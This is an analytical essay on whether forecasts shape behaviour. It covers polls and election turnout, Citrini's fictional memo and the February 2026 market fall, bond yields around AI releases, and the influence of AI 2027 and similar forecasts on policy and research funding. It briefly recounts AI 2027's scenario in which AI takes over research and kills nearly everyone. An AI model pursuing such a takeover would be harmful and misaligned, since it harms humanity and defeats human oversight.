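Polls can also shift votes in different directions. Brookings' *Figures of the week* describes an experiment by Kate Orkin that showed people in a low-income area of Johannesburg one of two polls before the 2016 local election. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the experiment found a bandwagon effect, the opposite of what they report for Switzerland. People may be less willing to change sides on a single issue, as in a referendum, than to switch between politicians.

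### A 90% chance of winning

Since 2008, websites such as FiveThirtyEight have combined polls into a *probabilistic forecast*, which gives each candidate's chance of winning. A small lead in the polls can translate into a very high chance. If a candidate polls at 52% in a two-way race, with a margin of error of 3 points, the chance of winning is about 90%. Westwood and colleagues note that the true error in polls is often about twice the stated sampling error. Doubling the margin to 6 points lowers the chance to about 74%.

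In one experiment, 4,151 Americans saw either a candidate's chance of winning or the expected share of the vote. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten mistook it for a share of the vote. In a separate game that imitated an election, people voted less as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50–50. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

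The game shows that probabilities can discourage voting, but it may exaggerate the size of the effect in real elections. Participants had little reason to feel a civic duty to vote in a game, so D in the model was probably close to zero, and their decisions depended mainly on whether they thought their vote would matter.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, when FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mishandled partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The odds of that outcome on the betting site PredictIt moved above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that people still relied on these forecasts. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them independently.

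They also suggest that such forecasts may have helped Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in 2016 by making her supporters overconfident. In a long-running national survey, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. More than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. If that belief lowered their chance of voting by 2.5 percentage points, it reduced Democratic turnout by about 0.75 points (30% × 2.5). That could have mattered because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each. But many Democrats would have expected an easy win without the forecasts, because ordinary polls also showed Clinton ahead. People with little interest in an election may also be both more likely to expect a clear winner and less likely to vote.

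## Have AI forecasts moved markets and investment?

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. AI has become good enough to replace office workers. Those who lose their jobs spend less, so the companies that sell to them cut costs by replacing more workers with AI. Citrini labelled the memo a scenario, not a prediction, but it could influence markets in the same way as a forecast.

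City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reported that the S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and IBM 13.2%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Citrini had an audience, and Fortune (2026) called its founder, James Van Geelen, the top finance writer on the newsletter site Substack.

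### One Monday, several causes

At least four things could have moved share prices that day, and the table shows which shares each one should have hit hardest. The falls for companies in the memo are early-afternoon figures from the financial news site Invezz. The falls for the three software companies in the last row come from *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026).

| Possible cause | Shares it should have hit hardest | What happened to them |
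|---|---|---|
| Citrini's memo | Companies that struggle in the scenario | DoorDash −7%, Mastercard −6.3%, Visa −4.5%, ServiceNow −4% |
| A new AI tool from Anthropic | IBM and IT consultancies | IBM −13.2%; consultancies also fell |
| New US tariffs | Importers, and the market as a whole | S&P 500 −1% |
| A software sell-off already under way | Software companies in general | Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9% |

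IBM's fall is the most dramatic of these figures, but it is the weakest evidence that the memo had an influence. That Monday, the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for updating programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that still handles most US cash machine transactions. IBM sells the mainframe computers that run many of these programs, and City AM reports that its shares fell after the announcement. Citrini's chapters on software, payments, jobs and private lending don't mention IBM. IBM is also one of only 30 companies whose share prices are averaged in the Dow, so its fall explains part of the Dow's drop.

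The sell-off in software shares had started weeks earlier. On 10 February, Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026) were already advising Citi's clients in *CIO Weekly Bulletin* about volatile software shares and the risk of disruption by AI. Fear of AI is therefore a confounder, because it could have made investors sell these shares and also eager to read the memo and pass it on.

A 1% fall in the S&P 500 is too common to be strong evidence that the memo moved the market. If the index's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it falls at least that far about one day in six. An event study of the index could detect the memo's effect only if the memo moved the whole market by about 2%. Even a move that large would be hard to attribute to the memo, because it came out while the market was closed, and Monday's opening prices reflected everything investors had learned over the weekend, including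 any news about tariffs.

### Companies in the memo and companies like them

Comparing individual companies is a better test. Barro noted in *Good Things Are Good* that shares of companies named in the memo fell especially sharply. A researcher could check whether the memo was the reason by comparing each named company with similar companies that the memo left out. If DoorDash fell 7% and similar delivery companies fell 5%, being named would account for 2 percentage points of DoorDash's drop.

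The reported figures can't replace that comparison. ServiceNow, which appears in the memo, fell by less than the three software companies in the table that the memo's software chapter leaves out, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if being named made a company fall further. But journalists tend to report the biggest falls, so a researcher would have to choose the comparison companies before looking at their returns.

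Even a careful comparison would measure only the effect of being named in the memo. Citrini argued that AI threatened any business that profits from customers' habits or impatience, so investors who believed this would have sold shares in unnamed delivery companies too. If the memo caused all of the 5% fall in those companies' shares, its full effect on DoorDash would be 7 points, not 2. On the other hand, Citrini may have picked companies that investors already considered vulnerable to AI, and these might have fallen further than others even without the memo.

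The memo's details suggest a sharper test. If investors were acting on the memo, the companies that did worst in its scenario should have fallen furthest on Monday. In the scenario, American Express suffers most among the card companies, and Visa recovers some of its losses while Mastercard doesn't. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, continues to report record revenues. Mastercard did fall further than Visa on Monday, but a single pair would come out in the right order half the time by chance. The memo covers dozens of companies, enough for a proper test.

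The memo's estimated effect also depends on how researchers calculate abnormal returns. Suppose a named company's abnormal return that Monday was −3.8%, and all companies exposed to AI fell 3 points more than the market model predicted. Only 0.8 points can then be attributed to the memo. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that leaving out such shared influences biases event studies, especially when markets are volatile or the event's timing is related to market conditions. Both were probably true here.

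Minute-by-minute prices would also show whether IBM's shares began falling when the market opened or only after Anthropic's announcement. No researcher appears to have published any of these tests for the memo. The claim that the memo moved the market rests mainly on timing and on the falls in the share prices of the companies it named.

### Did prices recover?

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days of the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 26 February in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. If the memo had only frightened investors temporarily, the share prices of the companies it named should have recovered, much as the experts' picks in the Dartboard column fell back. Nobody seems to have published this test either.

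The nearest evidence is an event study of news about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied 31 companies. Eight, including IBM, sold services for old computer systems, and 16 were banks, insurers and payment companies that might depend on such systems. The other seven, all large software and technology companies, were the benchmark. The table shows average abnormal returns relative to that benchmark. The row for 23 February is the difference between the two rows above it.

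| Trading days in 2026 | Companies serving old systems | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 23–25 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 24–25 February | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 23 February alone | −5.5% | −2.9% |
| 19–27 February | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Almost all of the fall that Gong treats as a response to the COBOL news happened on the first trading day after the memo. Gong reasoned that cheaper ways to update old systems could help the companies that use them, but the financial companies did worse than the benchmark, which fits the COBOL explanation poorly. The memo could explain their results, because its scenario is bad for card companies and life insurers, and the financial group includes American Express, Capital One and MetLife. General worry about the economy could also explain them.

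These figures also make a quick recovery unlikely. The financial companies could have regained their 2.9 points on 26 and 27 February only if they had lost about 5 points on 19 and 20 February, before the memo appeared. But the lack of a recovery doesn't show that the memo caused the fall. The COBOL news may have kept some prices down, and investors may not have found the rebuttal convincing.

Gong describes the study as exploratory, and its estimates have several weaknesses. Gong centred the main analysis on 24 February partly because that date gave the clearest differences between companies, which makes chance differences look stronger. The benchmark includes ServiceNow, so the estimates are too small if the memo pushed the benchmark down. IBM alone probably accounts for about 1.5 of the 5.5 points that its group lost on 23 February. The standard errors treat the companies as independent,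 although they all faced the same news on the same days.

The financial companies also lost 3.1% relative to the benchmark around 5 March, when Anthropic published research on AI and jobs, while the companies serving old systems barely moved. Gong suggests that investors had started to worry about how companies would reorganise around AI. But financial shares may also have been weak throughout this period for unrelated reasons. If so, that weakness would explain some of the fall in February.

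Later prices do not help measure the memo's influence, because other news also affected them. The S&P 500 slumped in November 2026 during a sell-off in AI shares, soon after the date of the market peak in Citrini's scenario, but by then prices had also responded to nine months of other news. Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, also writes that the market was not signalling fear of an AI-driven recession, the central event in the memo.

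### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major AI models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Unrelated news tends to cancel out over many events, so researchers can learn more from 30 dates than from one.

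They chose government bonds because bond prices depend on what investors expect for the whole economy, not on any company's profits. Investors have less reason to save if they think AI will make them much richer or might kill everyone. In either case they would buy fewer bonds, which would push yields up.

Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline started 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

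Many of the releases came close together, with 16 of the dates in 2025, so a single day could fall within six weeks of several releases. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among those releases. They then used two tests suited to small samples to check whether chance could explain the result.

- **Random dates.** They kept the number of releases in each year the same but chose the dates at random, and repeated this 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random.
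- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but moved the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other. It needs many months of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

They also split the releases by whether the median forecast for when general AI will arrive, on the forecasting site Metaculus, moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table shows *p-values*, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated.

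| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for releases that seemed to bring general AI closer, and weaker for all releases together. Leaving out any one date made little difference. When certain sets of two or three dates were left out, yields still fell, but the result for the 17 releases was no longer statistically significant. One of the dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and other news like this can easily affect the results in a sample this small.

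The reason yields fell is less clear. In a simple economic model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect faster growth. The gains from AI might go mainly to rich people, who save much of their income and would buy more bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

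They found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or on Nvidia's share price. But an index can stay flat while investors move money from some companies to others. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price follows growth in the use of AI. Over five days around releases by leading labs, the shares that followed it most closely outperformed those that followed it least by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The same shares also outperformed by 0.34% a week in weeks without a major release, so releases account for only part of their advantage.

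### Evidence and opinion

These studies don't show that forecasts about AI move markets, because investors might reasonably respond to a model's release and ignore a forecast. Investors can try a released model, and companies can start using it. A forecast gives them someone's opinion about what later models will do. The forecaster may know something that others don't, but readers have to take that on trust.

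In the 15 days before and after a new model's release, yields on 10-year government bonds tended to fall most when the Metaculus forecast moved earlier, with a correlation of about 0.5. Forecasters and investors could both have been reacting to the new model, so the correlation doesn't show that investors were following Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi use the forecasts only to judge whether a release was good or bad news about the speed of progress, and don't claim that the forecasts affected yields.

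The method could still work for forecasts. A researcher would list the publication dates of prominent forecasts, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, and compare market moves around those dates with moves around random dates in the same years. The list would have to include forecasts that nobody noticed at the time, because choosing only those that came before a big market move would guarantee an apparent effect. The researcher would also have to exclude forecasts published close to a major model release, which would be hard in a year with 16 release dates.

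A short list of forecasts could reveal only large effects. With five forecasts instead of 30 releases, random noise in the average would be about 2.4 times as large (√(30/5)). For an equally clear result, each forecast would have to move yields by roughly 0.25 percentage points, whereas a new model moved them by about 0.1. Comparing companies with high and low exposure to AI, as Borri and colleagues did, would probably detect smaller effects.

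### From prices to data centres

Changes in share prices and yields matter more if they affect what companies build. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on the bonds of financially strong companies also fell around releases that seemed to bring general AI closer. But if a company borrows $10 billion for data centres, a fall in yields of 0.1 percentage points saves it $10 million a year, which is unlikely to change its plans.

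Most of the companies named in reports of the February sell-off were not the ones building data centres. In Citrini's scenario, spending on AI keeps rising during the slump because companies under pressure replace staff with AI. Falling share prices add to that pressure. An executive who believed the memo might therefore buy more AI, which would make the scenario partly self-fulfilling. There is no good evidence so far that any company did this because of the memo.

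Spending plans were already growing before the memo appeared. Citi's *CIO Weekly Bulletin* (2026) of 3 February reported that expected 2026 capital spending by S&P 500 companies had risen by more than 5% in three months, driven by the largest cloud computing companies. Capital spending includes much besides data centres. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may have contributed to the increase, but so may better models and growing customer demand.

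Researchers can't separate these causes with difference-in-differences, because no similar group of companies missed the forecasts. Large cloud companies and their competitors abroad can all read them. Companies in other industries may have missed them, but a supermarket chain's spending doesn't show what a cloud company would have spent without the forecasts. The Bank of Italy's survey had the same problem before 2012 because it gave every participating firm the latest inflation rate.

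Spending can also influence forecasts. More data centres give AI developers more computing power, so a forecaster who learns of new spending plans may predict faster progress. AI companies also know things that outside forecasters don't, such as how their unreleased models perform. If this knowledge leads a company to expand and its staff to make bolder public predictions, spending will rise after the predictions even if nobody acted on them.

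A forecast would need a very large effect to stand out in total spending. Suppose three-month revisions to companies' combined spending plans normally have a standard deviation of 5%. The revision after a single forecast would be statistically significant only if it exceeded 1.96 × 5%, or about 10%. For planned spending of $500 billion, that would be about $50 billion. A forecast that led the companies to spend an extra $5 billion would have a large effect by most standards, but it would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions.

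Comparing individual companies would not help much. Suppose executives at two of the five largest spenders took a forecast seriously and those at the other three did not, and each company's plans normally vary by 10%. The two groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant (1.96 × 10 × √(1/2 + 1/3)). Executives who take such forecasts seriously may have been planning to spend more anyway.

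### Company filings and investor statements

Because there are so few companies, researchers may learn more from documents than from statistics. They could use *process tracing*, which tests a causal claim about a single case against documents, dates and testimony. Large US companies report their capital spending every quarter, and many also disclose commitments to buy equipment or lease buildings. If a company signed its contracts before a forecast came out, the forecast can't have caused them. If it raised its planned spending soon afterwards, researchers could look at the reasons it gave and check whether customer orders had grown enough to explain the increase.

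The words in these documents are weaker evidence than the dates. An executive speaking to shareholders has more reason to mention customer demand than an essay about 2028. An executive who does mention a forecast may be using it to justify a decision the company had already made. Counting words in filings may also be unreliable. Gong scored companies by how often their filings used terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe", but the scores did not reliably predict how far their shares fell in February. Board papers and internal emails would be better evidence, though they usually become public only through lawsuits or investigations.

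Investors' statements could help explain the February sell-off. If a fund manager told clients that week that the fund had sold its Visa shares because of Citrini's memo, and trading records confirmed the sale, that would be good evidence that the memo changed one decision. Public records of what funds own are less useful because large US investment managers disclose only their quarter-end shareholdings. Comparing December with March can't show whether a fund sold on 23 February or a month later.

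## Have AI forecasts changed policy or research?

An AI timeline forecast could affect policy through public opinion, because voters who expect AI to take their jobs soon may press politicians to act. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this idea on 2,440 American adults. Theirs seems to be the only published experiment that randomised the date in an AI forecast. Three groups read that experts expected AI to arrive that could replace workers in many jobs, from legal clerks to nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no date.

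AI forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more worried about unemployment than people who had read none, but no more supportive of any of the policies.

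The combined result reflects the effect of hearing any forecast, not the effect of the date given for AI's arrival. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable. The difference could also be due to chance, since comparing three groups with a fourth gives up to a 14% probability of at least one false positive.

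Reading the forecasts also barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment can't show what they would want from the government if they believed AI would replace them within two years. It suggests that reading a predicted date once is not enough to convince them.

A larger experiment did change opinions about policy, but it used political statements instead of dated forecasts. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. Among those who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

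| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (points) | Change in share mentioning job losses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement contained both a prediction of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and a promise of policies to protect workers. Readers may have responded to the promise as much as to the prediction.

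The statements didn't make people more willing to sign a petition about AI, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

The little evidence available on officials is similar to the evidence on voters, though the two groups may react differently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which some officials read a prompt about AI's long-term effects before saying whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to 2100. The prompt had no statistically significant effect on their answers.

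Opinion polls show more concern than these experiments might suggest. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most Americans support strong regulation of AI and that concern is growing rapidly. The institute had already taken a side in the debate by warning against overriding state AI laws, though it says it tried to word its questions neutrally. Forecasts may have contributed to the growing concern, but a poll can't separate their effect from that of people using AI themselves and reading about what new models can do.

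### How process tracing works

Major decisions about AI policy are few, and each has its own history, so researchers mostly have to study them one at a time. In process tracing, they list the steps by which a forecast could have changed a decision and the evidence each step should have left, then do the same for rival explanations. A piece of evidence supports the forecast's influence only if it would have been less likely without that influence.

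Suppose a minister tightens export controls on AI chips a month after a prominent forecast, and a researcher initially sees a 20% chance that the forecast influenced the decision. The table shows how each of two documents, on its own, would change that estimate. The figures are invented.

| Document | Chance of finding it if the forecast mattered | Chance of finding it if not | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
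|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the forecast in the minister's briefing papers | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| An email in which the minister gives the forecast as the reason | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

The calculation uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forecast mattered / chance of it if not).

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Finding the email multiplies the odds by 20% / 1% = 20, which makes them 5 to 1, or an 83% chance.

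Political scientists call looking for the summary a *hoop test*, because the claim is no longer plausible if the summary isn't found. Finding it doesn't prove much, since ministers receive many papers that change nothing. The email would be a *smoking gun*, because finding it would nearly prove the claim. Its absence means little, since ministers rarely write down their reasons so plainly.

The simplest hoop test is to check the dates, since a forecast can't have caused a decision made before anyone had read it. To rule out rival causes, the researcher needs evidence that would look different depending on which cause was responsible. For example, if a powerful new AI model also came out that month, drafts of the export rules could show whether the minister had decided to tighten them before the model's release.

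### AI 2027 and the Vice President

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Like Citrini's memo, it is a scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far better than people at every intellectual task, while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

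The AI 2027 team did not want its scenario to come true, and a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* denies that they were trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says they wanted to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least to get critics to explain exactly where they disagreed.

*AI 2027* got attention. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and its writers gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's blog post about the reaction.

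US Vice President JD Vance seems to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published on 15 May (Douthat, 2025). Axios' *First look* (2026) says that Vance read *AI 2027*, while the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he "appeared to reference" it.

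Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* takes this as a sign that AI 2027 failed to make a pause seem worth considering, and argues that readers mostly saw the scenario as a warning about losing to China. If so, it could have encouraged the race it warned about. A commenter replies that Washington's usual answer is to go faster, so getting Vance not to reject a pause outright was a success. Neither side knows how Vance would have answered if he hadn't read the scenario.

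The claim that *AI 2027* changed US policy is easier to test. Most of the policy dates below come from Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes an order that told AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and issues one to remove "barriers" to American leadership in AI |
| February 2025 | Vance says in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future |
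| April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| May 2025 | Vance says he has read it |
| June 2025 | The government drops the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute |
| Spring 2026 | Officials press Republican lawmakers in two states to weaken or abandon AI safety bills |
| Spring 2026 | Officials discuss reviewing powerful AI models before their release |

*AI 2027* can't have caused the government's initial policy of removing restrictions, because that policy came first. The government also showed no sign of greater caution in the months after Vance read the forecast. It changed direction about a year later, but Platformer attributes that change to how good Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had become at exploiting weaknesses in software.

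The government's response fits that explanation. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to Mythos instead of about 50, and the National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. A general worry about superintelligence would not explain why officials focused on one model and on computer security.

*AI 2027* may still have contributed. In its scenario, the US government takes AI more seriously in early 2027, possibly after seeing what it could do in cyberwarfare. Officials who had read this may have been quicker to see Mythos as dangerous. But *AI 2027* may also have correctly predicted what would alarm a government, in which case the resemblance reflects the forecast's information content rather than its influence. A researcher would need records of how officials discussed Mythos to tell which explanation is right. Memos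 comparing it with the AI systems in the scenario would be good evidence of influence.

Eli Lifland, who wrote much of *AI 2027*, makes more modest claims about its influence. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said it got more attention than he had expected, and that many people had come to see that powerful AI could arrive quickly. He also thought that people who took up AI safety because of it probably understood the danger better than they would have otherwise. He was disappointed that few people had built on it with good work of their own.

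These claims are about beliefs and careers. Lifland didn't say the scenario had changed any policy when he described its reception. Authors usually have a reason to exaggerate their influence, so his omission is weak evidence that there was no obvious policy change to report. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

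### When the authors changed their dates

If officials had based policy on *AI 2027*, they should have reconsidered that policy when the authors lengthened their timelines. In April 2025, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks by 2028. By January 2026, he had moved that date to the end of 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

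At least one official noticed that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* were lengthening their timelines. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the scenario, writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled. Marcus also says that the United States had built its whole national AI policy around the idea that the kind of AI it described was imminent.

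Krishnan's anger may mean that he believed the forecast and acted on it, or that he had disliked it all along and welcomed the chance to say so. Marcus's claim is broader than *AI 2027*, since officials could have got the idea elsewhere. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a similar prediction that Anthropic sent to the White House in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out.

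The timing of the policy change doesn't show whether the forecast influenced it either. The forecasters shortened their timelines again in early April 2026, before the reports that officials were discussing reviews of new models. That order is consistent with influence, but Mythos appeared at about the same time, and it explains the officials' focus on computer security better than the shorter timelines do.

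A change in a forecast can help measure the forecast's influence if the change is unrelated to how fast AI is improving. Two parts of this episode nearly meet this condition.

- **Corrections to the model.** In July 2025, Lifland moved his own date from 2031 to 2033, partly because he had corrected mistakes in the group's forecasting model. Correcting a mistake in a formula reveals nothing new about AI itself. In this respect it resembles the measurement errors that economists look for in early growth figures.
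- **Mistakes in the press.** In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project replied that they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of estimate from the new model. Lifland said on the podcast that the most likely year had hardly changed. Readers who missed the correction would therefore have believed in a longer delay than the authors did, much as investors briefly believed in a French downgrade that never happened.

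A survey of officials before and after the January stories could have shown whether the exaggerated delay changed their views, but no one seems to have run one. Even with a survey, the cause of any change might have been hard to identify, because Lifland's correction came in the same month as other news about AI, and he also cites evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI is progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. A self-defeating forecast would produce a shortfall like this by leading people to slow AI down, but as with the Ebola projections, at least part of the gap would have appeared even if nobody had acted on the forecast. Kokotajlo already thought 2027 was somewhat too early when he published the scenario, and he and his coauthors say they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at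 the start.

The same update made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. The CDC's estimate of Ebola cases without further intervention was conditional in the same way. If governments do slow AI down, AI arriving later than forecast won't show that the forecasts were wrong, but it will also be harder to check whether they were right.

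The authors' worst prediction was about the public's reaction. They expected 4% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. By mid-2026, the survey they were using showed no progress towards that figure, though they think AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier. People who say they worry about AI when a pollster asks about it can still name something else as the country's biggest problem.

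### A call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI as capable as people could plausibly arrive by 2027. He predicted that the US government would run a national project to build superintelligence, and thought it would need to do so to stay ahead of China. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence.

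The essay could have influenced the commission, since it came out five months before the commission's proposal and the two closely resemble each other. But the commission had its own reasons to propose a race, because Congress set it up in 2000 to study the security risks of America's relationship with China. It had also held a hearing on AI and other new technologies in February 2024, before the essay appeared. The shared comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of influence, since people had compared AI with the project for years.

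Drafts of the recommendation would be more useful. If the commission's staff had been planning something smaller, such as more research grants, and switched to a national project after June, the essay would be a more likely cause. If the idea was already in their notes in the spring, it can't have come from the essay. Emails in which commissioners discussed the essay could be conclusive evidence, but only if they connected it to the recommendation. Commissioners may also have talked to the same people in the AI industry as Aschenbrenner, in which case those conversations could have influenced both the essay and the recommendation.

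Even if the essay influenced the recommendation, that would not show that it influenced government policy, because the commission can advise Congress but can't set up or fund a programme. A researcher would have to trace any later law or budget separately.

### Research and its funders

Forecasts might change research more easily than national policy, because a single funder can decide what to support. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, when she published a draft report on AI timelines in September 2020. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050.

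Open Philanthropy had made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016 and given $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so the report can't explain why the organization entered the field. Its existing interest probably led to both the report and later grants. The number of grants it made after 2020 is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence.

The report could still have changed how the funder spent its money. If transformative AI is 30 years away, it makes sense to fund doctoral students who will do their best work in the 2030s, but if it is ten years away, the money may do more good in projects that give results soon. A researcher could look for such a shift by comparing the grants planned before the report with those made afterwards.

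Cotra's change of mind in August 2022, when she brought her median forward to about 2040, offers another possible test. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so a funder that started to spend faster in 2023 may have been reacting to ChatGPT. Only decisions made between August and November would be good evidence, and many grants take longer than that to arrange. The original report has a similar problem, since OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, a few months before it.

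Some funders give a forecast as a reason for a grant. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announces $30,000 for a team led by Bengusu Ozcan, who explains AI scenarios to European policymakers. It says that the reception of *AI 2027* in the United States had been encouraging. This is direct testimony about one decision, but the blogger Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, had helped to write *AI 2027*. He may have supported such work anyway, and his decision is weak evidence of how other funders respond.

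Another of Alexander's grants addressed worries about self-fulfilling forecasts. AI models learn from text, so some critics fear that stories about dangerous AI could teach models to be dangerous. In that case, a forecast could help fulfil itself without persuading anyone. Alexander was sceptical, but he gave $5,000 to a project to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI behaves well, in case it helped.

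### What researchers say changed their minds

Researchers' own explanations for changing their forecasts are useful but incomplete. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its authors' timelines, with reasons for many of the changes. The table shows Lifland's median forecast of when AI will match top experts.

| When | Change in median | Lifland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | AI did better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
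| January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | He forgets exactly, but probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revised forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | He forgets, but partly spending time with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from his group's model, and better AI test scores than he had expected |

New AI abilities appear in three of the four explanations, so they are the main alternative to other people's forecasts as a cause. Cotra's forecast appears once, qualified by "perhaps". Lifland studies timelines professionally and kept records of his estimates, yet he couldn't fully remember the reasons for two large changes. Other researchers will probably remember even less about why they chose a project several years ago.

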